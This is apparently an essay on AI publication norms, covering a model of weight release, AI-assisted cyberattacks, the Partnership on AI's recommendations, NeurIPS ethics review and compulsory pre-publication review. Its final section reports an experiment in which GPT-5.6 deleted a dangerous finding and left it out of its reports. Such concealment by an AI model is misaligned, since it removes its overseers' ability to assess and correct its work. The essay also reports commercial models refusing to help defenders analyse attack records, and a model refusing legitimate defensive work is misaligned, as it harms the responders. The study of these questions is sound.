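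Commey assumes that the lab keeps to the policy it announces. If it withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute, by building one, stealing one or waiting for a competitor's release. Each group has a constant chance of success at any moment, independent of the other's, and a substitute is either good enough or useless. If the group's rate is *r* per year, its average wait is 1/*r* years, and its chance of having a substitute by year *t* is 1 − exp(−*rt*). In the basic version everyone can use published weights immediately, so by year *t* release has added this much expected capability:

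*q* × exp(−*rt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries (an average wait of just over a year) and 0.70 for defenders (about 17 months). If the model is equally useful to both (*q* = 1), then at the one-year mark release has added 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. Withholding the model sets defenders back more, because a larger share of adversaries would have found a substitute by then. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so release adds nearly the full 1.0 for them.

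Commey also measures how long each group has the capability if the lab withholds the model, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *k*, this equals *r* / (*k*(*r* + *k*)), which rises with *r*, the rate at which the group finds a substitute. Withholding therefore gives adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

That does not settle whether release is better overall. In the simplest version of the model, let *L* be the net loss from releasing the weights if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a share of the harm adversaries would do with the model from the first day. When *L* is between 0 and 1, release becomes the better choice once the adversaries' rate exceeds

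*k* × *L* / (1 − *L*)

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and an invented *L* of 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 per year. Release would then be better if adversaries would otherwise take less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If *L* is 1 or more, for example because opportunistic misuse would be severe, withholding is better however quickly adversaries would find one.

Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate *m* and have a head start of *w* years, the chance of this is

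*m* / (*m* + *r*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *r*)*w*))

where *r* is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline figures, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (*m* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*r* = 4) it works only 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely helps.

Commey then compared the four policies across 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, withholding in 18.3% and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of values and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Withholding was best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and in 7.7% with narrower ones.

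Much of the difference from Shevlane and Dafoe depends on who the defenders are. If they are companies like Facebook, they find substitutes quickly, and the model's result matches Shevlane and Dafoe's. When defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at a rate of 0.2, release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders within a year. If the defenders are hospitals or volunteers who maintain free software, withholding may hurt them most.

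Commey gives an example from July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This is only one incident, but it shows that restrictions can delay defenders when they are responding to an attack.

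Commey's model does not refute the rule about the whole field, because it leaves out the influence one lab can have on others, which the rule is meant to account for. The model assumes that a lab's own choice does not affect how quickly adversaries find substitutes, even though those substitutes include competitors' releases. Some labs withheld their models after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, so one lab's restraint can slow the others. The rule makes sense for deciding which norm to support and for a lab whose example others will follow, while Commey's question is better for a lab that nobody will follow.

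There may be more labs of that kind now. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best open-weight models in July 2026 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Software became harder to defend

Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between AI and software depends on software being easy to repair. Repair had become harder by late 2026, because AI tools were finding flaws faster than organisations could comfortably fix them. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. One security executive said emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing.

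Some of the patches caused trouble themselves. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the patching that followed.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made in September about why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's program can detect whether a break-in worked, and the attacker loses little if it fails. A defender works on live systems, often has no clear sign of success, and can cause the outage they are trying to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. At that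 point nobody had seen the number of attacks rise as fast as the number of patches.

Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes attackers combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to hosted ones, with software that security teams had built to test their own defences. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Google reported that attackers were also using AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it repairs. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe had listed this use of defensive knowledge for attack as a factor in whether publication helps attackers or defenders. Publishing a patch now puts anyone who is slow to install it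 at greater risk.

Still, good software defences exist. The NCSC said that the attackers were using known weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. In the 2020 framework's terms, solutions are available but have become harder to spread. Experts disagree about which side AI helps more overall. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them, while Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, thought it was more valuable to defenders.

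Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Judged by counterfactual possession, they should matter little, because the attackers already had the knowledge, yet attacks rose. The framework can account for this through the time and money needed to apply knowledge. That factor deserves more weight than it got in 2019, when people argued mostly about whether attackers could build a model at all.

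Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software vulnerabilities and AI misuse is less sharp than it was in 2020, but only because software has become harder to defend. A software update still cannot stop a company's employees from trusting a familiar voice.

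## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations and what followed

The Partnership on AI wanted to change the habits of the whole field, whereas Whittlestone and Ovadya, like Shevlane and Dafoe, wrote mainly for someone deciding what to do with a piece of research. In May 2021 it made six recommendations, two each for researchers, research team leaders, and conferences and journals. It also looked beyond misuse to what it called downstream consequences, the eventual effects of research on society, including accidents, unsuitable applications, and effects several steps removed from the original work.

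The Partnership cannot make anyone follow its advice. It describes itself as a multistakeholder organisation, and contributors to the paper came from Google, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a civil-liberties group), and the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The Partnership noted that the paper did not represent the views of any particular member.

### Why researchers share responsibility

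The Partnership had spent two years holding workshops and small consultations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit, held two workshops with the Partnership on 13 and 20 May 2020 and drew on them for its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The institute wanted every conference to require a broader impact statement for each paper, and it wanted stricter standards for publishing riskier research. It also warned that a statement written after the work was finished could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research.

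People at the Partnership's events disagreed about whether researchers were responsible for any of this. Some thought their only job was to advance science, while others felt responsible but had no idea what to do.

The Partnership sided with the second group. It argued that researchers have the same moral obligations as everyone else, and that these apply especially where they have expertise others lack. Governments and companies pay for AI research because they expect it to have an impact, so researchers cannot treat that impact as a separate subject. Researchers can also change a project early, when change is easiest. The Partnership pointed out that biosecurity researchers already widely accept some such responsibility.

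This is a good argument that researchers have some responsibility, but it does not show that they can predict the effects of their work. The Partnership conceded that predicting indirect effects requires knowledge from many fields, and it expected regulators, companies and the public to do their share. A researcher could accept this responsibility and still doubt that an author can do much to fulfil it by writing about a single paper.

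### What researchers and their managers should do

The Partnership first asked researchers to report more in their papers, whether or not a conference requires it. They should say how large their contribution is and why they did the work. For example, someone who publishes a method for manipulating video could mention special effects in films as a legitimate use, and point to software that detects altered footage. Researchers should also discuss possible good and bad consequences and report how much computing power they used, which helps others reproduce the work, estimate its environmental cost, and judge what an attacker would need to train something similar.

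Second, the Partnership asked researchers to make it normal to talk about consequences. They could hold a seminar on the possible effects of a project, ask a supervisor what uses they foresee, or work with people from other disciplines.

The Partnership recommended that research leaders start reviewing the consequences of research while a team is still choosing its ideas. A review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation. The Partnership suggested having some colleagues imagine how the work could affect the world while others look for ways to prevent harm. It also suggested hiring a social scientist and consulting the communities the work might affect. It did not want to rely on the existing boards that approve research on human subjects, because in the United States they mostly do not cover privately funded work and usually consider only the people taking part in a study.

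The Partnership also recommends that leaders commend researchers who identify possible harms. These researchers may fear losing a grant, having a paper rejected, or being delayed by a review while a rival publishes first. Praise from a manager does little to prevent a rival from getting the credit. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried a more practical remedy, which Shevlane describes. Physicists would send papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date it received them and delay publishing them, so that the physicists could later prove they had been first. The scheme failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. The Partnership's project page also mentions researchers losing credit, but none of the six recommendations creates a register of this kind.

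### Two reviews at conferences and journals

The Partnership asked conferences and journals to have peer reviewers judge whether authors have engaged properly with the consequences of their work, much as reviewers already judge whether authors have engaged with earlier research. It recommended that a separate panel of experts from several disciplines, rather than the reviewers, decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish. The panel would consider papers that someone has flagged as a significant risk and that are otherwise good enough to accept.

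The separation exists because authors will hide risks if admitting them can get a paper rejected. Peer reviewers should give credit to an author who writes frankly about how criminals could use a voice-cloning model. The panel should not rely only on the risks the author lists, so that authors gain nothing by omitting any.

The other main design choice was to make the amount of discussion proportional to the paper's contribution. A paper that slightly improves face recognition could include a sentence or two and cite an existing account of surveillance, while a paper reporting a breakthrough should include much more. This saves work and keeps hundreds of papers from repeating the same general warnings, since authors only have to discuss what their own paper adds.

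The Montreal institute's proposal differed by tying the requirements to risk, which can be large even when the contribution is small. The Partnership recognised that a minor improvement might push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and it left such cases to the expert panel, but someone has to flag the paper first. The rule does not help much with the slow drip problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described, where no single step looks dangerous.

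The Partnership expected the panel to restrict papers only rarely. It thought the responsible course for most research was to publish it as widely as possible, so that people could benefit from it and find and fix the harms. Where the risk was too great, the panel could remove sensitive details, ask for a staged release, or share the code only with vetted people.

### Objections the Partnership anticipated

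The Partnership discussed the drawbacks of its own advice at some length. The most obvious is the extra work for researchers already rushing to meet deadlines and for overworked reviewers. The Partnership suggested a shared database of experts who could help, but admitted that some of them would have no employer to pay for their time.

The work could also become a formality. The Partnership thought clear guidance, example statements and transparent decisions would help, and that slow or arbitrary reviews would make researchers resent the idea. Even a conscientious review could create a false sense of security, so the Partnership wanted reflection to continue as the research developed. But a conference reviews a paper only once, so that would depend on the researchers and their managers.

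The Partnership on AI proposed separating the two reviews to discourage authors from understating risks. It proposed nothing specific to stop authors from understating their contribution to avoid discussing the consequences, though this is probably a small problem, since conferences reward novelty. It also worried that a frank discussion could give criminals ideas. In that case, the authors could show the discussion to reviewers and leave parts of it out of the published paper.

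Finally, people disagree about what counts as harmful. The Partnership replied that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about quality, and that international human rights law offers some common ground. The comparison with peer review is only partly reassuring, because an author can send a rejected paper to another conference. That makes unfair rejections less serious, but it also lets an author try to publish a paper that a panel has rightly judged too dangerous.

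The Partnership proposed that the field sort research into risk levels, as biologists do. It listed some features that might put work in a higher level, such as making an activity vastly easier to do on a large scale, enabling the impersonation of people, or departing radically from existing methods. It left defining the levels for later and did not say where the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk should be.

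The Partnership also left open whether AI needs an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. It hoped that AI would not need a disaster before getting such a body, but it had doubts about using the board as a model. The board belongs to one country, and in one case it recommended removing parts of some research, then reversed that recommendation after the scientists revised their manuscript, so nobody found out whether they would have followed it.

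### Ethics review at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS conference had begun its own experiment in 2020, a year before the Partnership's paper. It required papers to include a broader impact statement on how the work might affect society, and let reviewers send papers to specialist ethics reviewers. Some work at the 2019 conference had drawn complaints on Twitter, including a paper on generating a picture of someone's face from a recording of their voice. Brent Hecht and colleagues had proposed broader impact statements in 2018, because computing researchers usually described the benefits of their work and left out the harms.

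Shevlane studied the experiment for his dissertation. Some of his 42 interviews, including one with a 2020 organiser, concerned the conferences, and he also examined 14 papers and their reviews. He cites an analysis by Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who found that about 90% of papers in 2020 included a statement. The rest declared that the requirement did not apply. Statements averaged about seven sentences.

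Most authors complied with the requirement, but many disliked it. In a 2020 survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, one researcher wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified or overworked, although some said the exercise had made them think.

Thirteen papers went through ethics review in 2020, and the organisers rejected four of them on ethical grounds. They accepted about 1,900 papers that year. For 2021 they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. They also recruited 105 ethics reviewers and extended ethics review to any flagged paper, not just those likely to be accepted. In 2021 they rejected one paper on ethical grounds, accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected nearly 7,000 for academic reasons.

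NeurIPS announced its checklist in March 2021, before the Partnership's paper appeared, so the paper did not cause it. But the conference later tried something close to the two reviews that the Partnership recommended. Its separate group of experts mostly judged how well authors had discussed the consequences of their research, which the Partnership wanted ordinary reviewers to do, and hardly anyone judged the harm itself.

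One 2021 paper, for example, described how to identify people from the way they play chess. The method might also work on other behaviour, such as how people write, and the organisers asked the authors to address this. They added a section arguing that it was better to study identification in a harmless setting first, and the organisers accepted the paper. An ethics reviewer complained that another paper, on controlling machine-written text, was too optimistic about preventing misuse, which the reviewer called an "extremely complex socio-technical problem". The authors copied the phrase into their paper, which was also accepted.

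The organisers would not regard this as a failure. They said the 2021 reviews were meant to educate researchers and prompt reflection, not to police submissions. The reviews may have changed researchers' attitudes, but Shevlane did not try to measure this.

### Why the practice took hold but did little to limit risk

According to Shevlane, the conference requirements took hold because organisers used the power they already had. Researchers need conference papers for their careers, so they will fill in a checklist to get one accepted. By 2022 the main conferences on language processing, as well as CVPR, ICLR and ICML, were asking for or encouraging some discussion of ethics or risk. OpenAI's online interface for GPT-3 had taken hold because the company could sell access. The interface gave OpenAI far more control over misuse than a conference has.

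Peer review discouraged candour. An academic who works on neural networks told Shevlane that authors avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer, so they write about safe subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Other interviewees thought that lawyers and publicity staff would check industry researchers' statements.

A paper submitted to ICLR in 2022 shows how this can happen. The authors wrote that their work bore on building machines with general intelligence, which "might go out of human control". A reviewer said that this lacked nuance and asked them to address the specific implications of their paper. They deleted the warning and wrote that they could foresee no negative effects. This is awkward for the Partnership, because the reviewer acted as it recommends, judging only the quality of the discussion and asking the authors to stick to what their own paper added. Separating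 the two reviews does not protect authors from a reviewer who dislikes what they say.

A single paper is also often the wrong thing to assess. Researchers introduced backpropagation, the method that adjusts a neural network's weights during training, in a 1986 paper. It became important only later, when combined with other techniques and much more computing power, so no statement written in 1986 could have described its consequences. Fewer than 20% of the papers at NeurIPS in 2019 were about applications, and the effects of the rest depend on what other people build with them.

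Rejection is also a crude measure. NeurIPS gave OpenAI's GPT-3 paper a Best Paper award in 2020, although OpenAI had delayed publishing it for fear of speeding up AI development and critics worried about bias and misuse. An AI safety researcher agreed with Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are often, roughly speaking, the best ones, and a conference that rejected its best papers would not last long. Removing details or restricting code, as the Partnership suggested, would be less drastic. But authors often post their papers and code online before the reviewers have finished, so there may be little left to restrict.

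### Compulsory review

The obvious alternative to voluntary norms is compulsory review. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how this might work under a hypothetical international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Review before publication is one of the paper's 28 mechanisms for checking that countries and labs comply.

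Organisations and researchers whose work came close to the banned kinds would have to submit their results to an international authority before publishing them. Software could do much of the checking. The authority could also require them to register their research plans in advance, which would cover work they never meant to publish. Such powers have precedents in US law, which treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret by default and, under a 1951 act, lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

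Compulsion would deal with labs that ignore a norm while their competitors follow it, and with authors who take rejected papers elsewhere, but not with people who keep their research secret. Scher cites Peter Barnett's estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind two leading language models with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Eight such chips are more than most people have at home, but too few for any known method to detect reliably. Scher therefore expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way of finding secret projects.

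The paper deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so an authority would still need something like the risk levels that the Partnership never drew up. Its mistakes would also matter more as its power grew. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Under the Partnership's scheme, an author who disagrees with a panel can at least publish elsewhere.

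### When an AI model makes the discovery

All six recommendations assume that a human researcher knows what the research has found. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what AI models do when they make the discovery themselves. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had made and verified a finding that no human could reach in a lifetime. In the scenario, the model's only message was a progress report to an organisation, and such reports often leaked to the military. They listed the main finding alongside two or three others from the same field (mathematics, biology or physics) and did not tell the model that any of them was dangerous.

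When the main finding was dangerous, GPT-5.6 left it out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the result and did not report it. In one case it deleted the only copy of a proof that would break much of today's encryption, then read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. Three other models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and reported every deletion.

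GPT-5.6 may have been right that these results were dangerous. But unless someone reports such results, a review panel cannot assess them and a manager cannot commend the warning. The other models' behaviour fits the Partnership's approach much better, because a person who learns that a model has deleted something can ask why.

The experiment gave the models only one way to communicate, and they knew it was insecure. A model with a private channel to a review panel might have used it, so Kezin and colleagues have not shown that GPT-5.6 would hide a discovery from a lab that offered such a channel. Still, a lab that lets AI models do research would be unwise to rely on their reports alone. Scher's list includes keeping records that inspectors can audit and having software review research code. Labs could use both to look for unreported results, and Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI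 researcher raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a human one.
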